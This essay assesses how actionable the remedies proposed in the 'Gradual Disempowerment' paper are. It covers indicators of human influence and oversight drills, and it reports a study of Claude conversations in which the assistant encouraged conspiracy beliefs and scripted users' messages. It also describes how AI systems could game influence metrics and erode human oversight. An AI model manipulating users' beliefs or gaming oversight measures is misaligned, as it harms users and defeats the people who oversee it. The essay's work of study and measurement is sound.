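# How actionable are the proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment?

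## What did the gradual disempowerment paper propose, and what would make a proposal actionable?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their societies because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in one role after another, without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea at length. Writers on catastrophic AI risk had mostly focused on people using AI to mount cyberattacks or build bioweapons, and on an AI system with the wrong goals abruptly taking control, perhaps after deceiving its makers. In the paper's scenario, every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. A company replaces its accountants with AI and a ministry replaces its case officers, for ordinary reasons of cost and quality, and after enough such choices people's actions have little effect.

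The paper appeared in January 2025. That July, Kulveit and colleagues published a shorter version as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main academic meetings. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), in which one researcher called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

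### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

"Gradual Disempowerment" is about societal systems, the large structures that people shape and depend on. It covers the economy, culture and the state, and starts from the claim that these systems currently serve people fairly well. Farms and shops supply food that people want to eat, and voters can remove a government that fails them. The authors call such systems "aligned", a term from AI safety for an AI system whose behaviour matches what people want from it. They stress that societies are not automatically aligned.

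"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that societal systems stay aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for people. A factory stands idle when its workers stay home, and a government that relies mostly on taxing wages has a reason to keep wage-earners healthy, educated and reasonably content, regardless of how its ministers feel about them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He also said that liberal democracy is recent, that it spread because states that educated their people and shared power with them grew richer and fought better than their rivals, and that moral enlightenment had little to do with it.

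If AI does people's work more cheaply, employers and governments can do without people and lose nothing, so implicit alignment fades. Explicit alignment also fades, though this is less obvious. Consumers influence an economy only while they have income to spend. A strike threatens only an employer who needs the strikers, and a government that could ignore an election without consequences would have less reason to honour the result.

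"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that societal systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have. For example, editors at a publisher whose income depends on attention already have a reason to print what makes readers angry, and software that tests thousands of headlines a day would find the one that angers readers most sooner than the editors could.

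People would presumably notice some of this and try to stop it. The argument depends on the links between the three systems, because people would use each one to repair the others. Suppose voters ask the state to protect their jobs. The companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their growing revenues on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The protection weakens, the companies replace more workers, and they have more to spend the next time. A government that draws its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer taxes, and AI may give it new ways to shape what those citizens think.

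The last step of the argument is that disempowerment could be permanent. Societies have done abhorrent things, but even the worst regimes relied on people, which gave those people some influence and meant that a regime collapsed if it failed to meet basic needs. If regimes no longer relied on people, that limit would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowered people as those "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Since people need a good deal of the world's resources to live well, Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction or something similar.

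The argument depends mostly on implicit alignment, the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. If institutions stay friendly to people mainly because of law, habit and ordinary decency, then replacing workers creates a serious but familiar problem of distributing income. If they do so mainly because they need people, the problem is new. "Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen its absence, which also makes the claim hard to check.

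Duvenaud offers the English aristocracy as a partial precedent. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could watch the Industrial Revolution happen, yet they missed most of the new wealth. This counts against the idea that people will stay in charge because they will own the machines. But he says the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and he admits he has no decisive argument against people collecting some small rent forever.

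The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the starting claim that societal systems are fairly aligned today. This matters for remedies because a plan to preserve people's current influence assumes that they have it. If the starting claim is too generous, the governance proposals that rest on it may aim at the wrong thing. Other critics doubt that the risk differs from older worries about AI.

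### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. Duvenaud illustrated the difference to Wiblin with the example of a family that has opted out of the economy and lives comfortably on an acre of land, while a machine economy grows around it to hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's economy.

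As an invented example, if the economy grows a thousandfold and a family's income grows tenfold, the family is richer than ever, with better medicine and cheaper goods. But it is relatively disempowered, because its share of all income has fallen to a hundredth of what it was and its influence over what the economy does has probably fallen at least as far. Land or energy could also become scarce if machine industries can profitably use all that is available. If the price of land rises a hundredfold, the family can afford only a tenth of the land it could before. If it can no longer afford food and shelter, its disempowerment is absolute.

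Duvenaud thinks the comfortable phase could last a long time, and that the frightening one would begin only after the economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. He thinks people might lose the contest for political power before then. That order complicates any remedy, because incomes, prices and health could all improve while people still have enough influence to act. The usual welfare statistics would then give no warning, and a politician who proposed costly precautions would be addressing voters who had never been better off.

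### What Kulveit and colleagues suggested doing

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of remedy: measuring human influence, limiting what people hand over to AI, strengthening human control of institutions, and aligning society as a whole with human interests.

| Category | Items in the January 2025 paper |
|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Economic indicators: labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of AI spending that nobody supervises, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people |
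| | Cultural indicators: the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and changes in how culture passes between people |
| | Political indicators: the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can still follow it), the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security services, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes |
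| | Indicators of how a loss of influence in one system affects the others |
| | Three research priorities: telling helpful AI assistance from displacement, finding the thresholds past which people's influence is critically compromised, and measuring how well interventions work |
| Limit what people hand over to AI | Rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI autonomy in particular domains, and restrict AI ownership of assets or participation in markets |
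| | Progressive taxes on revenue from AI, to redistribute money to people and subsidise their participation in key sectors |
| | Cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or too little accountable |
| Strengthen human control | Faster, more representative and more robust democratic processes |
| | A requirement that people be able to understand AI systems or their outputs, in fields such as law and science |
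| | AI representatives (the authors write "AI delegates"): AI systems that act for a person's interests and can keep up with other AI systems |
| | Institutions that stay robust when human labour is obsolete |
| | Tools for forecasting, and for collective cooperation and bargaining |
| | Research on the relationship between people and the larger multi-agent systems they belong to |
| Align society as a whole | Fundamental research on "ecosystem alignment": how to keep human values and agency inside a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AI systems |

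The entries differ greatly in kind. A parliament could vote on a tax next year, and statistical offices already publish labour's share of national income. Ecosystem alignment is a field that the authors, in January 2025, were asking others to found. They also regarded the limits in the second category as stopgaps, because companies have a reason to evade rules that give up valuable uses of AI.

They acknowledged in their summary, in bold, that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and added that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be sufficient. Sympathetic readers didn't have a plan either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper as the good statement of the problem he had been waiting for, but he knew of no good solution, and all the options he could see looked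 horrible. In *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the editors thought the issue potentially very important but found it unclear what anyone could do about it, if the risk is genuine.

### Decision-maker, mechanism, test

Even without a complete plan, an individual proposal that addresses a small part of the problem can be worth acting on if someone could start on it and later find out whether it had helped. That person needs three pieces of information.

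To be actionable, a proposal must identify a decision-maker, meaning a named person or body with the power to carry it out. "Governments" and "society" are too vague. A financial regulator counts if its statute covers the matter, but if it would first need a new law, the decision-maker is the legislature.

An actionable proposal needs a mechanism, meaning the steps by which it would preserve or restore human influence. Influence is people's effective ability to change what a societal system does, which is different from formal authority over it. A monarch who signs every bill has formal authority but almost no influence. A proposal can easily stop short of influence. A tax that raises people's incomes does good, but if it leaves them dependent on the state that pays them, it may have moved the weakness from the economy to the state, which is the burden shifting that *Gradual Disempowerment*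 warns about.

Proposals also need a test, an observation chosen in advance that would show whether they had worked. Otherwise, almost any result can be presented as a success. For example, after a government adopts a rule on human oversight, ministers can credit the rule if AI use grows more slowly, or say that it made people trust AI if use grows faster.

Deciding what to observe is hard. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that long discussions of losing control to AI seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say an entity in control must be able to set and revise its goals, and must have a working loop in which it senses its surroundings, decides and intervenes. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, and the goals of its parts must fit together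 well enough.

A test has to specify whose influence it tracks and over what, because a clerk may be fully in control of a file while the public has lost control of the office. The definition also includes setting goals, so a survey that asks whether people get what they want would miss a population that gets everything it wants after AI systems have taught it what to want. Cultural disempowerment might take exactly this form.

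A proposal is actionable if it names a decision-maker, a mechanism and a test. It is partly specified if it names one or two of these, and an aspiration if it names none. Because "partly specified" covers both a bill that lacks only a test and a promising idea with no decision-maker, it helps to add which parts are missing. A proposal can also deserve one label as Kulveit and colleagues wrote it in January 2025 and another in December 2026, because other people may since have supplied the missing parts.

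These labels don't measure importance. A bad law can be actionable, and perhaps most great social changes began as aspirations.

### Cultural norms and a rule for insurers

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for cultural norms that support human agency and oppose AI that is too autonomous or not accountable enough. This proposal is an aspiration. Norms emerge from millions of choices, so the proposal has no decision-maker, and the paper doesn't suggest who might go first. It doesn't spell out a mechanism either. Perhaps customers would avoid companies that leave people no say, and the companies would change in response. But this guess conflicts with the paper's own argument. If AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, the culture that is supposed to generate protective norms is itself one of the systems in trouble. The paper also doesn't specify how widely people would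 have to hold such a norm, or what they would have to refuse to do, for it to count as established.

A small change would make the proposal more actionable. A medical association could write into its code of conduct that a doctor must tell patients when an AI system, not the doctor, chose their treatment. That version has a decision-maker and at least the beginnings of a mechanism, since patients who know can object. A yearly survey of whether patients were told, and how often an objection changed the treatment, would add a test.

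For contrast, here is an invented rule that passes. A country's health-insurance regulator, which licenses every insurer there, lets insurers use AI to recommend refusing claims. A named employee must decide each refusal and have the power to overturn the recommendation. Every year the regulator plants 500 wrong recommendations among each insurer's real ones, without telling the employees which they are. If the employees overturn fewer than 450 of these, the insurer must stop using AI for refusals until its staff pass a new round.

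The regulator is the decision-maker, and it can carry out its threat because it controls licences. The mechanism depends on the employee. As long as someone can recognise and reverse a wrong refusal, people can still change what the insurer does, and the prospect of losing the AI system gives the insurer a financial reason to allow that employee enough time and training. The test is the count out of 500.

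The planted errors are the most important part, even though the rule already requires a person to decide each case. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that the usual remedy of keeping a person in charge of an AI agent is not simple, because current designs impede effective oversight and long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, so it does not establish how fast the decline happens. But if it happens at all, a duty to review cannot be enough. For example, the insurer's employees might overturn 465 planted errors in the first year, 440 in the second and 380 in the third, while still signing every file. An inspector who checked signatures would report perfect compliance in all three years, even as the employees slid into rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI system's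 decisions without real scrutiny.

The rule as drafted also has a flaw. Employees who truly catch 90% of errors would average 450 out of 500, but luck would typically move the count by about seven in either direction, so they would fall short of 450 in nearly half of all years. A sensible regulator would set the pass mark somewhat below the standard it wants. It would also worry about employees who overturn everything to pass, although the insurer, which pays the claims, has its own reasons to prevent that.

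This rule would not solve gradual disempowerment. It protects one kind of decision in one industry in one country, so it would have very little effect on who controls the economy. It is actionable only in the sense that the regulator could start immediately and would know in a few years whether to continue.

### Does a research agenda need a decision-maker?

It may seem unfair to hold Kulveit and colleagues to this standard, since they were writing to establish that a problem exists, and much of what they list is open questions. On this view, a research agenda only needs to direct attention to the right questions, and naming a decision-maker can wait until there is something to decide.

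The objection is right about form, since it makes no sense to ask which regulator should carry out a study. But someone still has to carry out research, and each of the three requirements has a counterpart there. The decision-maker is the funder or research group that would do the work, the mechanism is how somebody would use the result, and the test is what would count as an answer. Researchers would need to know what they are looking for, but they would not have to promise success.

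The three research priorities in the January 2025 paper are good questions, and they illustrate why it matters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) restated all three for military AI and concluded that, even within that field, the subject still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It raised the reasonable worry that a subtle decline in human control might go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. Seventeen months after the original paper, the questions were still in much the same state. Progress has come where particular people took on a particular measurement, as with *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations between people and AI assistants.

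Some research is too early even for this, because it is still trying to work out what the question is. Duvenaud told Wiblin that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very vague and very hard to pin down, since one has to define what it means for a group to want something and then work out what would have happened otherwise. He regards clarifying them as some of the most basic groundwork. Such conceptual work can still be given a modest test, in which two people independently apply the proposed definition to the same ten historical cases to see whether they agree on where people lost influence.

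A project that Duvenaud described in the same interview meets the adapted standard better than most. He and several others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, were training a language model only on text written up to 1930. They would then show it real headlines from 1940 and measure how much probability it assigned to them. They could improve these forecasts by adjusting the model's instructions and extra training, then apply the same method to a model with data up to 2025 and ask for the headlines of 2035. The group is identifiable, and the test is clear because the model's forecasts for 1940 can be checked against real headlines.

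The mechanism is weak because better forecasts preserve human influence only if someone with power acts on them in time. Duvenaud himself predicts that politicians will promise human oversight but that competition will keep them from delivering it. The test is also limited because no society stopped needing its people between 1930 and 1940. A model could forecast that decade very well without showing that it could foresee the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

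## Can human influence over an economy, a culture or a state be measured?

Nobody can check a forecast of lost influence without a way to measure influence, and Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their four kinds of remedy. They acknowledged that for many societal systems they had no external reference point for judging how well the system serves people. Most of their proposed indicators instead measure how much AI does or how much people still earn, and only some have supporting data.

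### Labour's share and AI's share

Labour's share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a quarterly figure for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), this share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, though BLS is due to revise the figure on 8 December. For the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

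Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the share had stayed close to 60% for over a century. Their number comes from a different dataset, so the gap between 60% and 49.6% does not show that the share fell by ten points.

In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, so workers could buy slightly more with an hour's pay but received a smaller share of what they produced. Relative disempowerment would look like this in its early stages, but there is little sign yet that AI is the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably reflected factors that predate generative AI. They did most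 of this work by June 2026, so it may already understate adoption.

The bigger weakness is that labour's share measures income, which can diverge from influence. A few thousand AI engineers on enormous salaries could keep the share high while millions of other people left work. A bank could also keep its whole credit department on the payroll but have the staff approve whatever an AI system recommends. Labour's share wouldn't fall until the bank stopped paying them, perhaps years after they had stopped making the decisions.

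Kulveit and colleagues also want an AI share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, does not have one. BEA (2026) explained that official statistics contain no AI industry because many sectors produce AI. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak note in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables behind GDP have separate lines for three kinds of powered saw blade but none for AI alone. They think new government surveys to fix this would take many years. In June, the bureau's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy within the year, but they did not seem to have appeared by early December.

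The most developed unofficial estimate of AI GDP is about $250 billion for 2025, a little under 1% of US GDP. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that every American data centre and AI laboratory is on one island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. AI GDP is the value of what the island produces minus the value of what it imports. They estimate computing from electricity use and price it at rental rates. That gives $110 billion of computing invested in new models, plus $164 billion of services, minus $23 billion for power and labour. They state that several inputs are assumptions, including an even split of computing between building models and running them.

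Their estimate grew about 145% in 2025 in current dollars. Adjusted for quality, it grew more than 2,600%, to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is more than the US economy produced in 2023. Dividing that figure by GDP would not give a sensible share, so a usable share has to be in current prices. But current prices hide much of what AI does, because its price falls almost as fast as its output grows.

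Suppose an insurer replaces a claims department that costs $10 million a year with an AI service that costs $200,000. Wages fall by $10 million, while AI GDP rises by at most $200,000, a fiftieth as much. The rest goes to higher profits for the insurer or lower premiums for its customers. AI's share of GDP could therefore stay small even as AI displaces many workers. Korinek and McKelvey also think that the price of AI may stop falling once AI competes mainly with human wages, and that AI's growth could then show up abruptly in headline statistics. Both possibilities make AI's share of GDP a poor early-warning indicator.

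The research group Epoch AI tracks data centre investment as a share of GDP, but this is less useful because it measures spending on building AI, not the output AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues also wanted to compare wealth in AI-heavy industries with wealth in industries that rely on people, but statisticians can't do this because official statistics don't define an AI industry. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge statistical agencies to begin "satellite accounts" now, which are separate tables that gather data on one activity from the many industries that contain it.

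### Decisions and spending

The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems would come closer to measuring influence, as would the amount AI systems spend without supervision. No statistical office appears to publish either figure. Surveys ask firms whether they use AI, but a firm that uses it to tidy up emails can give the same answer as one that uses it to choose which factories to close.

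Human influence is hard to measure mostly because it is hard to define. Suppose an AI system ranks forty plants by cost, the finance director passes the ranking on, and the board votes to close the bottom three without asking how the system produced it. The company's lawyers would say that the board made the decision, and they could point to the minutes. A statistician counting the major decisions made by AI would have to settle in advance how seriously a board must consider an alternative for the decision to count as human. The statistician would also need a cut-off for "major", perhaps any decision that ends more than 100 jobs.

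Spending is easier to measure, since each payment has an amount and a date. An auditor could draw 200 payments at random from a company's ledger and check whether a person could have stopped each one before the money moved. Some payments would already fail this test, because software has bought shares, advertising slots and warehouse stock for years without anyone approving each order. Few people regard an automatic order of printer paper as a loss of human control. Personal AI agents that shop for their owners would add to the number of payments that fail.

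### Culture and the state

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI produces. The restriction to widely consumed content matters because AI's share of what is produced can be far larger than its share of what people consume. The music service Deezer, which runs a detector on the tracks it receives, reported in November 2025 that more than a third of each day's new tracks were entirely AI-generated, but that these drew only about 0.5% of its streams. Those figures cover one company and one medium, and there seems to be no official counterpart for news, video or books. Detectors also struggle when people mix their own writing with AI drafts. The measure would also miss AI's influence over distribution, since a script written by a person would count as human even if a recommendation algorithm put it in front of ten million viewers.

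If *Memetic Capture* (2026) is right, this gap matters more than the economic ones. It argues that the spiral of disempowerment starts in culture, because culture gives people the values with which they govern markets and states. Cultural indicators should then change first, but they are among those with the least data. The argument relies on the claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The paper cites a 2014 essay for this, and researchers still dispute how large those effects are.

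One suggested indicator of human influence over the state is the complexity of legislation. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, measures something similar for US federal regulations by counting words such as "shall" and "must". But rules accumulated for decades before AI could draft them, and few citizens ever read them. AI could also make such counts a poor guide to whether people can understand the rules. A chatbot can explain a 900-page act to someone who would never have read it, while an AI system might draft short, plain rules whose combined effects nobody can foresee.

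A more direct measure would be to give people a new law and ten realistic cases, then check how often they correctly predict the outcomes. An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues more generally that people may be more disempowered when they are less able to predict a system's behavior.

AI's role in lawmaking and security is even harder to measure. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the 2024 lists had more than 1,700 entries in total. A tool that sorts press cuttings counts the same as one that picks people for investigation. The lists also leave out Congress, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

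The Pentagon has trouble measuring its own progress on a programme that links American forces' sensors and commanders, in which AI is meant to analyse the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* mentions that in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office recommended a framework for measuring that progress. Foreign inspectors would have even less information. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by its neutron emissions, but a command centre where officers make the decisions looks the same from outside as one where they only confirm what an AI recommends.

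### Two economies with the same AI share

Adoption figures alone cannot show whether AI is providing useful assistance or displacing human influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of all programmers having AI write all their code, which wouldn't necessarily disempower them and would please many people. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with the people concerned.

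The post also considers POWER, a formal measure from AI research. Roughly, it is the average of how well someone could achieve each of many possible goals from their present position if they always made the best move. The problem is that people may not know the best move. In the post's example, an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person's score would be enormous, but they would have no more real influence than before.

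In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw a more practical distinction between handing decisions to AI and being disempowered. People who hand over decisions may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

In each of two invented economies, Arden and Brill, AI systems produce 40% of output and make 10,000 major business decisions a year. As a drill, regulators in each country pick 100 of these decisions at random and tell the companies to reverse them within 90 days, for example by restoring a cancelled supplier or restarting a product line. Companies in Arden have kept staff who understand the work, and contracts that let them change AI suppliers, so they reverse 80 of the 100. Companies in Brill let those staff go years ago, and they reverse 5.

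If the sampled decisions are typical and each affects a similar amount of output, then AI decisions that people can't undo cover 8% of output in Arden (40% × 20%) and 38% in Brill (40% × 95%). If Arden's AI share then rose to 60% but its companies got better at the drill and could undo 90% of the sampled decisions, Arden's figure would fall to 6% (60% × 10%). An official who tracked only the AI share would worry about Arden even though this figure had fallen.

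A sample of 100 is enough here, since chance would typically move Arden's score by about four and Brill's by about two. It matters more that the sample is random. If the regulators counted successful complaints instead, Brill could look healthy because its people had given up complaining. Running the drill before and after a new law would show whether the law had helped.

The drill wastes money when companies reverse sound decisions. It also can't detect whether AI systems have already shaped what people want. *Who's in Charge?* is more useful on that question because it draws on records of real conversations.

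### Thresholds, and someone who has to act

Nobody seems to have found a threshold past which people's influence is critically compromised, which is unsurprising because no society has yet crossed one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but concede that neither has an agreed scale. Knowing whether the gap is widening would also not be enough to judge whether it is safe.

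A legislature could choose a threshold, as it does for speed limits, but revisions to the data could change whether the law applies. BLS's *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) put labour's share at 52.8%, a record low. After the September revision of the national accounts, BLS described the third quarter's 53.0% as the record low, so the second quarter's figure must have risen to at least that. A law that applied whenever the share was below 53% would have taken effect at 52.8% and lapsed after the September revision.

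Early signs of feedback between systems are also missing. Kulveit and colleagues suggested looking at AI's part in lobbying. American lobbyists file quarterly reports, so anyone can add up what AI companies spend on lobbying, but the reports don't show how much of the work is done by AI. Higher spending alone would be weak evidence of feedback, because growing industries usually lobby more. To establish a feedback loop, researchers would have to show that lobbying weakened a rule, that the weaker rule raised the companies' revenue, and that the revenue paid for more lobbying.

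*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, suggests another sign. Its governments attend to people's economic welfare mainly through emergency relief when a sector visibly collapses, while the slow erosion continues. A budget office could look for this pattern by comparing relief with long-term spending, though so far the pattern is only part of a scenario.

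Good indicators and sensible thresholds would not ensure a response. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no defined locus of authority and no deliberately designed control loop, so nobody has a duty to respond at that scale. Individual countries do have authorities, but no American law appears to require action when labour's share of income reaches a record low. A commenter on the measuring post also warned that institutions can identify a failure correctly and still respond slowly, or refuse to respond because they fear liability.

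US unemployment insurance has a working trigger. Under a 1970 federal law, a state must pay up to 13 extra weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. The Department of Labor publishes notices of which states qualify, and the payments don't need a new vote.

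The 120% condition would be a bad model for gradual disempowerment because it catches sudden rises in unemployment but can miss lasting problems. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer looked high compared with the previous two years, and Congress had to let states look back three years to keep the benefits going.

A law meant to respond to a slow decline in labour's share needs a fixed threshold, because an average of recent years falls along with the share. Suppose a law applied whenever the share fell more than 5% below its average for the previous two years, and the share fell by half a point every year from 53%. In the first year, the share would be only 1.4% below the average. The law would not apply until the share had dropped to about 14%, more than 75 years later.

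### Who gains from a low reading?

States can influence the unemployment rate that triggers extra weeks of benefits. A state that tightens its eligibility rules has fewer claimants and therefore a lower rate, even if no one has found a job. States normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks, so a lower rate can save them money.

Indicators of human influence would be easier to game. If a regulator penalised companies for the fraction of decisions that AI makes, a company could tell an employee to click "approve" on every decision and report that AI made none. A publisher could have an editor change one sentence in each AI-written article. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and an AI system told to improve a company's score would probably find such tricks faster than the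 company's lawyers. The random drill is harder to cheat. A company could prepare for it by keeping a team on standby to reverse decisions, but that would be a good result.

Governments have reasons both to track AI's effects and to hide them. Korinek and McKelvey argue that finance ministries need to track the AI sector because it may erode the wage taxes they depend on, and that "a windfall that cannot be seen cannot be shared." But a government that collects the windfall may prefer that voters not see it, and one that uses AI to watch protesters has a strong reason to publish nothing about AI in policing. In an earlier case, Argentina's government interfered with its statistical office from 2007. For years the office reported inflation far below private estimates, which reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked debt.

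Independent estimates are a partial defence. Korinek and McKelvey calculate American computing from electricity use and check it against chip sales, and outsiders can study both without the government's help. But there is no similar physical trace of who made a decision.

The table gives the verdicts, applying the three requirements in the form that fits research.

| Item | As written, January 2025 | December 2026 | Still missing |
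|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Partly specified | Partly specified | A level that prompts action, and a body that must act |
| AI share of GDP | Aspiration | Partly specified | An official series, and a link from output to influence |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-reliant industries | Aspiration | Aspiration | An official definition of an AI industry, a publisher and a use |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Aspiration | Aspiration | Definitions, a publisher and a use |
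| Unsupervised AI spending | Aspiration | Aspiration | Definitions, a publisher and a use |
| AI share of widely consumed content | Aspiration | Partly specified | Figures beyond single platforms, and a use for them |
| Complexity of legislation | Partly specified | Partly specified | Evidence of whether people understand the law, and a use for it |
| AI in lawmaking and security | Aspiration | Partly specified | Coverage of legislatures, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a use |
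| Feedback between systems | Aspiration | Aspiration | An agreed sign, someone to watch for it and a response |
| Telling assistance from displacement | Aspiration | Partly specified | Someone to run a test at national scale |
| Thresholds | Aspiration | Aspiration | Evidence for any particular level, and someone to set it |
| Measuring whether interventions work | Aspiration | Aspiration | A baseline, someone to repeat the measurement and a use |

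## Can a loss of influence be detected in how people use and supervise AI?

Chat logs and approval records can show behaviour that labour's share of income does not, such as a person letting a chatbot word her messages or approving a hundred AI decisions in a morning. Researchers have begun to study both kinds of record, and *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of chat logs. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". The other two worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant whose conversations the study examined.

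### A week of conversations with Claude

The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not match those values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife against their own values, or draft a public comment that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who has GPS but has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

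A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has the potential to disempower that patient, whether or not the doctor does so. The researchers counted actual disempowerment only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret over a message the AI had drafted.

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, no person read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. For beliefs, "moderate" might mean repeatedly telling a user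 that ordinary distraction looks like ADHD, and "severe" might mean confirming a delusion.

| What the study counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments, and likewise actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken a distorted action | 0.018% |
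| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, society and culture, and healthcare and wellness | About 5% each |
| The same, software development | Below 1% |

At a rate of 0.076%, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In one typical pattern, users asked what to text a romantic interest and received complete scripts, including how many hours to wait before sending. Some later wrote that "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement kept believing them, so a survey asking people whether AI had misled them would miss most of these cases.

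The study also rated emotional attachment, which partly carries out the proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" to track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. In 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner.

These rates are rough. To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time, but on a four-step scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of everything except "severe". Rare events are the bigger problem. Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it read. If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 200, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations would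 probably miss an error that rare. Other errors would make the rates too low. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, and people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot.

### What users liked, and what the trend means

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the personal subjects where it was already highest, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But the people giving ratings may have changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain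 about broken code, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause, and it is weak evidence that Claude's effect on its users got worse.

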